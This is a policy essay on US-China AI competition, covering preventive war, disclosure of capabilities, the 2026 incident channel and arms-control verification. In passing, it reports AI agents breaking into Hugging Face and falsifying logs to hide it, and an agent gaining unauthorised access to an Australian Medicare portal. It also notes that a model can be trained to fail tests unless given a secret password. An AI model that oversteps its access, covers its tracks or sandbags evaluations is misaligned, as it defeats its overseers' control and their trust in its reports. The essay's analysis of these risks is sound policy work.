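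Brundage thinks the speed of AI progress is itself the danger. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage is right, the ambiguous period Kreps fears will be short whatever governments do, and keeping up with the changes will be the harder problem.

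Brundage's evidence that competition leads to carelessness comes from companies. Two years before he wrote, they sometimes held a finished model for many months before releasing it. By 2025 they were typically reporting a few days or weeks of outside testing. Better procedures might explain part of the change, but Brundage argues that companies with better procedures would have fixed more of the known faults before release. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did so. This is good evidence about companies under commercial pressure, but governments that fear for their survival might be more or less careful.

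Brundage describes two ways that haste could lead to war. Automated military systems could react to each other so fast that fighting escalated before any leader understood what was happening, much as trading programs caused a stock-market "flash crash" in 2010. Or a state could believe that its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, and strike on incomplete information. He thinks AI could change the balance within weeks or months, whereas governments during the Cold War had years to develop doctrines and ways of talking to each other.

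Brundage wants rivals to see more of each other's work, through common safety standards, independent audits and rewards for compliance. In extreme cases, a coalition could threaten military action against a state that broke the rules. He distinguishes this from a preventive attack because the state would have violated a known standard. The distinction would reassure only a state that had accepted the standard and trusted the auditors.

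Kreps and Brundage therefore disagree mainly about pace. Openness in a slow race would give governments time to interpret what they saw, and they would lose that time under the acceleration Kreps argues for.

### What nuclear weapons change, and what leaders believe

A rival has less to fear from AGI if its nuclear weapons remain secure. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares earlier conflict between great powers to wrestling, where the stronger side usually won, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

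AGI would give its owner real control over a nuclear rival only if it upset this auction. Fearon is as doubtful about a perfect missile defence as he is about a disarming strike. To get around such a defence, the threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory or hide them at sea before a crisis. A cyberattack on the threatened state's command system might work for a time, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before that state recovered.

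Even an enormous AI-driven economic boom wouldn't let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. New ideas also have to pass through factories and military organisations before they become weapons. Fearon expects the greater danger to come from terrorists and small groups who use AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that learns of a rival's AGI need not rush to attack, and the rival gains little leverage by revealing it. U.S. Secretary of State James Byrnes was similarly disappointed by how little leverage the atomic bomb gave him in London in 1945. The argument is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize disputed territory that a nuclear power didn't consider vital.

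Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon discounts superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of, which doesn't make it unlikely. The objection is only partly fair, because although Fearon does decline to plan for powers without limits, he also bases his case against a disarming strike on specific obstacles, such as decoys and the lack of realistic tests. Rendall and colleagues argue more convincingly that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

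Mueller builds his whole analysis on such fears. He argues that stability depends less on when AGI arrives, or on what it can do, than on what leaders believe about both. For the race to cause a war, someone must want to attack and must also decide that attacking is worth the risk. Mueller concentrates on the decision to act, and compares three ways of influencing it. The last column draws out what each would mean for disclosure:

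| Approach | How it discourages an attack | Main difficulty | What the owner would show or hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | The attack will probably fail | Large costs at once, and a single weak point may be enough | Hide where important facilities are |
| Threaten | The attack will bring heavy punishment | The threat may not be believable, or the attacker may stay hidden | Show that it can identify attackers and hit back |
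| Reassure | Peace is better than it looks | Reputations change slowly, and governments can break promises | Share plans, and perhaps technology |

A government can't fully combine these approaches. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion, but it also increases the rival's ability to attack. Hiding facilities protects them but makes it harder to reassure the rival. Mueller therefore favours measures that serve one approach without harming the others. For example, spare capacity makes an AI programme harder to destroy without threatening anyone, and the ability to trace a covert attack is useful in any strategy.

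He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, because the claim could frighten its rival. But the American government has less influence over beliefs about AGI than companies that want to attract investors. Rendall and colleagues see a similar problem in American talk of a race with China. They find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but they think it could feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. A company's boast to its shareholders can therefore affect a rival government as an official disclosure would, even if the boast is false.

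### Disclosing intentions

A government could try to reveal what it plans to do with AI instead of how capable its AI is. Bohr proposed something close to this for the atomic bomb. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten another state's survival, even if it could. They call such a threat "trampling".

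A credible promise is very difficult to make in the hardest case, where everyone is certain that America will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think the real case will be easier, because an adversary may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that America will get it, or that America would use it to trample others.

Suppose China would consider a preventive attack if it saw more than a 10% chance that America would gain a decisive advantage through AI and abuse it. Suppose also that China sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that America would gain it if so, and a 50% chance that America would then abuse it. Multiplied together, these give a 15% chance of abuse. If an American promise of restraint cut China's estimate of the last probability to 25%, the overall chance would fall to 7.5%, which is below the threshold. If China were certain that America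 would gain the advantage, the promise would have to cut that estimate to 10% or less.

Patell and Guest discuss two kinds of commitment. A costly signal can make aggression unattractive, for example when leaders stake their reputation on a public promise. A foreclosure guarantee would make trampling on the rival very difficult or impossible. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules an AI follows and changing who can authorise its use. They also consider more speculative measures, such as defences to protect the rival.

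Two problems make promises about AI weaker than ordinary diplomatic ones:

- **Power may shift.** If breaking a promise would do 10 units of harm to America's reputation and dominance is worth 100, an aggressive government would make the promise, wait and then break it. Other states might also be unable to punish a country that had become dominant.
- **Intentions may change.** An honest president can't bind a successor, and great power could change the same president's aims.

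Rivals may also fail to distinguish a government from its companies. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military reactions to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked DeepMind's abilities to the power of the American state. An official promise might therefore achieve little if rivals thought a private laboratory could ignore it, or that the government could take over the laboratory later.

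Commitments could also invite coercion. If America offers reassurance because it fears an attack, its rival may learn that threatening to attack brings concessions, and ask for more. Patell and Guest answer a related objection, that restraint would be an undeserved gift to an adversary, by arguing that America would benefit too, since a preventive war would harm it badly even if it won. That justifies a concession in one dispute, but the rival could still demand more afterwards. Restraint would be safer if America promised only to respect other states' survival and kept the means to resist lesser demands.

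### Avoiding the race, or surviving it

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing to build AGI are also reasons not to. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. But on those assumptions a rival would risk a great deal to stop America from building it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would increase the danger of war between great powers, make losing control of the AI more likely and weaken liberal democracy.

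They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would choose restraint if it trusted the other to do the same. The RAND game of Abraham and colleagues can also take this form, but becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from racing exceeds the shared danger. The two accounts therefore differ on how large the danger is and whether governments see it. A country that thinks superintelligence is safe will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it isn't.

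Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan seems to assume America could get that far without provoking China into a preventive war. A government also can't be sure it has time for safety work if it doesn't know how large its lead is.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare for whatever happens in the AI race rather than try to win or slow it. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, while keeping its long-term options open.

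This approach requires less knowledge of the rival than most of the others. A power grid that survives sabotage is useful whether China is one year behind or ten. Military countermeasures are harder to design against a weapon nobody has seen, and a rival could mistake them for preparations to attack. The strategy also relies largely on other policies to address accidents from hasty development.

### Disbelief as a brake

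Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. They think this may reduce the risk of preventive war, since leaders have little reason to fight over something they don't believe in. They add that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and that neither seems likely to go to war over research that looks harmless.

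Fear of nuclear war might not restrain a state. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. A demonstration meant to deter could provide evidence of that rapid self-improvement.

Leaders who dismiss superintelligence may also ignore the danger of losing control of it. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) asks whether people who work on AI policy should tell leaders how powerful AI may become, or mostly leave the subject alone and hope that the technology brings stability when it arrives. Most people would choose to inform leaders, but he admits that the case for doing so isn't conclusive. He takes the RAND study of preventive attack to mean that the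 AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

A government can't rely on its rival's disbelief for long. Chinese officials can read American newspapers and test American products, and their spies may see more. If a shocking demonstration or a leak suddenly convinced Chinese leaders, they would have little time to think. Telling them earlier, while the capability was still modest, would give up some of the protection their disbelief provides but leave more time to agree on rules.

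### Where the experts really disagree

Some of the disagreements are smaller than they look. Fearon and Katzke and Futerman both oppose a frantic race, though he doubts that AI would be decisive and they accept the assumption for the sake of argument. The experts part more clearly on these claims:

| Claim | More inclined to accept it | More inclined to doubt it | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
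| AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Fearon | Exercises in finding hidden submarines and launchers |
| Rivals could stop a leading AI programme without nuclear weapons | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr | Trials in which experts play saboteurs |
| Faster progress can be safer | Kreps | Brundage | Records of how competition affects safety testing |
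| A dominant state could make a believable promise of restraint | Patell and Guest, under uncertainty | Hendrycks and Khoja | Signs that rivals change their plans after such promises |
| Clearer evidence of progress calms a rival | Kreps | Rendall and colleagues, if the evidence shows runaway progress | Experiments with officials who start from different beliefs |

The last dispute matters most for disclosure, and both sides could be right about different rivals. One defence ministry might put the chance of a decisive American breakthrough at 60% and another at 5%. If a demonstration persuaded both that the true figure was about 30%, the first would have less reason to attack and the second would have more. An American government would therefore need to know what its rival already believed to predict the effect of an honest disclosure.

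## The public record: what governments and companies have disclosed about AI

Governments learn much of what they know about a rival's AI from company announcements. Officials have added test results, access restrictions and, since May 2026, some diplomatic agreements to the public record. That record can't show secret programmes or what governments tell each other in confidence, so the published documents could look the same even if American officials had privately demonstrated a system to Beijing.

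### What companies announced

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it publicly, to stop hackers from exploiting it, according to AFP in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. It gave access to a group of large companies and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws. Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

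Anthropic described only a few of these flaws, because software makers hadn't yet repaired most of them. One that it described had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For some of the others, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints, short codes computed from its secret reports, so that it could later prove that the reports already existed. This let the company advertise the model's strength without revealing those flaws to attackers.

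The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos and published results the same month. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. The institute also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a skilled person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

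A foreign government has more reason to believe the institute's results than Anthropic's own claims, because the institute doesn't sell the model. But with only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one. In May, the institute reported that AI's cyber abilities were growing faster than its earlier trend estimate.

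In August, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra might reach Critical, the highest level for cyber capability in the company's safety framework, and in September it said that the model had reached it. That level is for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

In its August statement, OpenAI came close to announcing shared ignorance, because it admitted that it didn't yet know how strong its model was. If a rival government believed the statement, it had a few weeks to check its own defences before the answer came. But OpenAI had set the threshold, run the tests and announced the result itself, so an outsider couldn't tell how far above the threshold Astra was.

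Companies have also revealed capabilities by accident. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. An agent here is a model that can carry out a long task by itself, using software tools. The incident is harder to dismiss as staged because nobody planned it as a demonstration.

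### Why company signals are hard to read

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguish four ways in which a signal can be costly. The examples in the last column are illustrations:

| Kind of cost | How it works | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Breaking a public promise would be damaging | A president promises to report serious AI accidents |
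| Sunk | The sender pays at the start and can't recover the money | A government builds a secure centre for foreign inspectors |
| Instalment | The sender keeps paying over time | A company lets outsiders test every new model |
| Reducible | The sender pays early but may earn the money back | A company makes its models easier to interpret, which later attracts customers |

Their study treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a signal of restraint, because Anthropic gave up a chance to be first. OpenAI also tried to signal care by publishing a long account of the dangers of its GPT-4 model. Imbrie and his co-authors thought the excitement over ChatGPT, released a few months earlier, overshadowed that signal. Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the study appeared.

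The limited release of Mythos could be a costly signal too, since Anthropic gave up sales. But a model supposedly too dangerous to sell also attracts attention and investors, which may offset some of the loss, so a foreign official can't easily tell how much the restraint cost the company.

It is also unclear whether a company's disclosure is a signal from the company or from its government. A company writes for customers, investors, regulators and its own staff, and may not have thought about Beijing at all. Foreign readers may still treat the company's achievement as part of the state's power, as Chinese military writing about AlphaGo showed.

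Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met suspicion in both Washington and Beijing when he called in September 2026 for tighter regulation of the most advanced AI. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while China's leaders and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help America.

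A government's own restrictions are easier to attribute. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos and Fable 5, another Anthropic model. A rival could reasonably infer that American officials took these models seriously enough to accept some harm to an American company. It could not infer how capable the models were, because officials who were unsure might suspend access as a precaution. Such a suspension also makes it harder for foreign experts, including those from friendly countries, to check the company's claims.

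### Measuring a rival's models from outside

Many Chinese companies publish their models as open weights, which means anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it. A foreign government can therefore test these models for as long as it likes without asking permission, whereas Cold War intelligence services had no such ready access to the other side's missiles.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software-engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

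CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China's, and its report warned of security risks in using DeepSeek's models. Beijing therefore has reason to distrust CAISI's choice of tests, but its own experts can check the results on the public benchmarks by running the same model.

Other researchers express the gap in months. They take the date when a leading model reached a certain score and count how long a model from the trailing group needed to match it. Epoch AI, an American research institute, combines many benchmarks into one scale for this purpose. Its estimates and the UK institute's measure somewhat different gaps:

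| Estimate | Who trails whom | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, October 2025 | Open-weight models behind the best models of any kind | About 3 months on average |
| UK institute, December 2025 | Open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch, January 2026 | Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Companies have released several generations of models since then, so none of these figures measures the gap in late 2026. The lag of open-weight models is also not the same as China's lag, because open-weight models can come from other countries and a Chinese company may keep its best model closed. A minister who confused the two would be making a mistake that could matter in a crisis.

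All of these methods miss unreleased models. Suppose the public gap is seven months. If only the American company has held back a better model for four months, the real gap is about eleven months. If only the Chinese company has done so, the gap is about three months. Public tests therefore can't settle how close the race is, and the effect of openness in the race models depends on that.

Testers also don't see what a government has done with a model after downloading it. An intelligence service could train the published version further on secret data and connect it to its own hacking tools. Testers face the same difficulties METR had in measuring models with the developer's help, but they must work without that help.

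How far behind a country is in AI also depends on whether one counts chips or models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country could be years behind in making chips but only months behind in models if it can still buy, rent or smuggle enough chips to train them.

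### An incident that reached Canberra late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI knew about this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. The report came 72 to 101 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI knew, depending on the exact dates in June and August.

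Australia is an American ally, and nobody seems to have suspected an attack by Washington. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, and Chinese investigators had traced the intrusion to an American company in July, American officials might have denied the accusation in good faith, because neither they nor OpenAI would have known it was true.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thought both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents before they could set up a system to warn each other. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. Each would probably also need technical staff for the job.

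An example shows why the domestic half matters so much. Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down a Chinese hospital, and Beijing initially thinks it 60% likely to be an accident. American officials who know of an accident report it promptly nine times in ten. After a deliberate attack, they falsely claim an accident half the time. Beijing's belief that it was an accident then changes as follows:

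| How often American officials learn of an accident in time | After a prompt American claim of accident | After American silence |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 73% | 23% |
| Three times in ten | 45% | 69% |

A prompt claim of accident reassures Beijing if American companies report quickly to their government. If they report slowly, the claim makes Beijing more suspicious, because honest officials usually wouldn't know yet what had happened. The result also depends on how often the attacker would lie. If it would falsely claim an accident only one time in ten, Beijing's belief that the event was an accident would rise to 80% even with slow reporting. Beijing can't observe how often the attacker would lie, but it may be able to see whether American law requires companies to report.

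### The agreement of September 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and a Chinese spokesman then confirmed that they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on it. Bessent said the United States wanted a "protocol", particularly to keep such models away from non-state actors. The Standard notes that Mythos had already drawn attention to the danger of AI hacking, but it also lists autonomous weapons and AI-designed bioweapons as shared worries. Its report doesn't establish that the model's announcement caused the talks.

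Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed the Trump administration had called for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. A government that offers to share information may therefore look weak to its rival, even when it has the stronger models.

American and Chinese trade negotiators met from 20 to 23 September. China's Ministry of Commerce, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue and had already held a first session on AI's risks and benefits. Because both men run their countries' trade talks, the dialogue has senior leaders who meet often, but it is also tied to disputes over tariffs and chips.

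Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments published what they had agreed. The American text comes from a White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text appeared in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua.

| Subject | White House wording | Chinese wording |
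|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

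"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. Beijing's list doesn't include this agreement, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is mostly cosmetic, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could argue that the model wasn't "super intelligence".

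Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Triolo thought the likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. A case like the Medicare one would have met Triolo's threshold but might not have met Chan's.

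His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have an interest in reporting the accidents. A government that has ordered an attack won't report it honestly, so at most the other government could use the channel to ask about the attack and receive a denial. Sisson thought that both leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons.

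Trump and Xi didn't promise to slow down AI development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke at the White House about keeping AI under human control. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations allowed. In his view, the US is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

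### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November, which Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents and said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

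This was one government's expectation, and the text Beijing published in September does not mention testing. Exchanging information about testing would still be useful, because the common tests Kreps suggests would depend on it. Each government would also learn more about its own system from better tests, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge can increase the danger.

Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US was offering to discuss how to test powerful models while making it harder for China to train them. The policies are compatible, but a suspicious official in Beijing could easily read the offer as a way to learn how well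 the restrictions were working.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The fullest Chinese account is a Xinhua report by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"). They report that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. They also report that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

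Bessent gave a more specific account on American television the next day. According to AsiaOne, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese report does not mention such an agreement. Xi may have agreed privately and chosen not to publish it, or Bessent may have presented a general remark about human control as a firmer commitment.

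The firmer version has a precedent in the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Bessent's description would extend this to all major military operations, though his wording varied between "any military decisions" and only "major" ones. In making such a promise, a government discloses its intentions, but neither government has announced a way to check it.

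Neither Yang and Wang's report nor Reuters' account of Bessent's interview mentions an exchange of testing practices. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Beijing's stated position

Chinese officials have been consistent about their general aims. Foreign Minister Wang Yi argued on 23 October that China and the United States have "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI well together. He wanted them to guard against risks and discuss global rules and standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global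 governance* reports.

No official said in these statements how strong China's best systems are. Xi came closest on 18 November, when he told business leaders that large AI models had "emerged in large numbers" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). An intelligence analyst would learn nothing from that remark. China's companies reveal far more by publishing their models.

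Beijing has reasons to take these public positions whatever it privately intends. A call for rules under the United Nations appeals to countries that fear American dominance, and it would also suit a government that is behind and wants to limit the country in the lead. But Beijing also agreed to a channel through which it might have to admit its own accidents, and a government interested only in propaganda would have had less reason to do that.

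### Incidents and methods, but not capabilities

By late November 2026 the two governments had dealt very differently with the kinds of information they might disclose:

| Kind of information | Public status |
|---|---|
| Views on AI's risks and benefits | Both agreed to exchange them and held a first session in September |
| Incidents | Both agreed to set up a channel, but neither published a threshold or procedure |
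| Testing methods | Bessent expected an exchange, with no matching Chinese text |
| Human control of military action | Bessent reported an agreement, while China published only a general statement |
| Capabilities | Neither announced any agreement to disclose them |

Incidents are a sensible place to start because the two governments' interests overlap. A government that reports an accident wants its rival to believe that it meant no harm, and the rival wants to avoid retaliating by mistake. But a government that reports its strength has a strong incentive to misrepresent it. Sam Bresnick, also of CSET, told VOA that a conversation about risk was the "low-hanging fruit".

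But the categories overlap in practice. A government that admits an escaped agent broke into a well-defended hospital network also discloses that the agent was capable of it. The victim learns about its own weakness and may ask how the agent got in so that it can repair the flaw. If the agent came from an unreleased model, the report might be the first time anyone outside the company hears of that model. Triolo expected the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

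A government might therefore keep quiet about the accidents that matter most, those involving its strongest and most secret systems. It could also report an accident partly to show off what its systems can do, so a rival would have to judge whether the report was meant as an apology or a threat.

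## Verification: what can be proved about an AI system without giving it away

The agreements that Trump and Xi announced in 2026 depend on each side's word. Verification would let a government check its rival's claims for itself, which matters most when the rival has a reason to lie. But an inspector who examines a secret AI system may also learn how to copy it, defeat it or bomb it.

### Too little access or too much

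Governments could save enormous sums by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. Fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could let inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse such access because inspectors would see more than the banned weapons.

In their model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. The monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter the first state, but reveal so little that the second state gains more from keeping the deal than from using what it learns to attack or build up its own forces.

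Suppose government A promises not to train AI models above a certain size, and government B inspects A's data centres. If A breaks the promise, it gains 30 if B misses it and loses 20 if B catches it, so A stays honest only if B has at least a 60% chance of catching it. Keeping the deal is worth 30 to B. Attacking A would be worth −10 if B knew nothing about the sites, but inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also show B where to strike. If each ten-percentage-point increase in B's chance of detecting cheating adds 5 to the value of an attack, B keeps the deal only while that chance is 80% or less.

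| Situation | Detection needed to keep A honest | Most detection A can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| More secrets near the chips (each ten points add 8) | 60% | 50% | No |
| Successful cheating would gain A 180 | 90% | 80% | No |

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could be as thorough as they needed to be. So a technique that confirmed one fact about an AI system and revealed nothing else would remove what they regard as the main obstacle to arms control.

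The historical cases cover arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful limits applied to large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed Washington would use them to help overthrow the regime.

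Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. In the model, inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never raise a false alarm, whereas an AI inspector could easily mistake a large commercial training run for a forbidden one. The model also assumes that everyone knows at once when a state has succeeded in arming, but a government could finish an AI system and keep it secret. Inspectors might therefore have to catch cheating more reliably than the model suggests.

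### AI in the "dead zone"

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask how a technology's civilian uses affect the chances of controlling its military ones, since governments don't want to lose the civilian benefits. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so a government can disguise one as the other. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system. By contrast, visiting a nuclear power station tells inspectors little about a country's conventional forces.

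Vaynman and Volpe therefore want governments to keep military AI recognisable instead of trying to limit AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on standards for making it recognisable, such as digital watermarks, distinct hardware or separate networks. Members would audit one another, and allies would have to meet the standards to receive military AI.

In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, military planners had put missiles in hardened underground silos, while space agencies had kept their rockets above ground. These policy choices made two similar technologies easy to tell apart.

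Companies might join for commercial reasons, since governments are large customers and could choose to buy only from members. The American chemical industry accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

The cartel's weakness is that a watermark identifies only the systems that their owner chooses to mark. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would work only if incentives to cheat were low. A secret advantage would have to be small and short-lived, and the first state to reach AGI must not gain the power to eliminate its adversaries. The proposal is therefore least useful to a government that fears a decisive strategic advantage. The marks would help rivals bargain over a particular kind of weapon but wouldn't show how strong it was.

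Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and wouldn't be integrated into the economy. They add that inspection has worked under such conditions before.

The two pairs are partly describing different things. Vaynman and Volpe write mainly about AI that armies and companies already use, for example in drones or logistics. Katzke and Futerman write about a huge project to create one system. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports their case. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips for training but only a few to run afterwards, so inspectors have much more to look for during training.

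Companies train commercial models on the same kinds of chips that a secret superintelligence project would use, so such a project inside a company could look like work on its next product. Inspectors have a better chance of telling large training runs from small ones than of telling military runs from civilian ones.

### Having it, lacking it and not using it

A government might want to prove that it has a capability, that it lacks one, or that it won't use one, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

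A demonstration can prove that a government has a capability, but failed tests cannot prove that it lacks one. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a government that ran the model 1,000 times could expect about 30 successes.

A test result applies only to the instructions and tools the testers used. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. A tester who didn't know that phrase would have underestimated the models. An owner that wants to look weak can also train its model to fail unless someone enters a secret password.

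To show that it lacks a capability, a government would do better to prove that it lacks the means to build it. It could show that it has too few chips, or that its chips have been used for other work. Such proof is never complete, as Iraq found when it tried to show that it had no weapons of mass destruction, but it doesn't depend on a model performing at its full ability in tests.

A government that has trained a dangerous model can't credibly show a rival that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. Barnett calls verified deletion of a model an unsolved problem. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A limit agreed before training is therefore much easier to verify.

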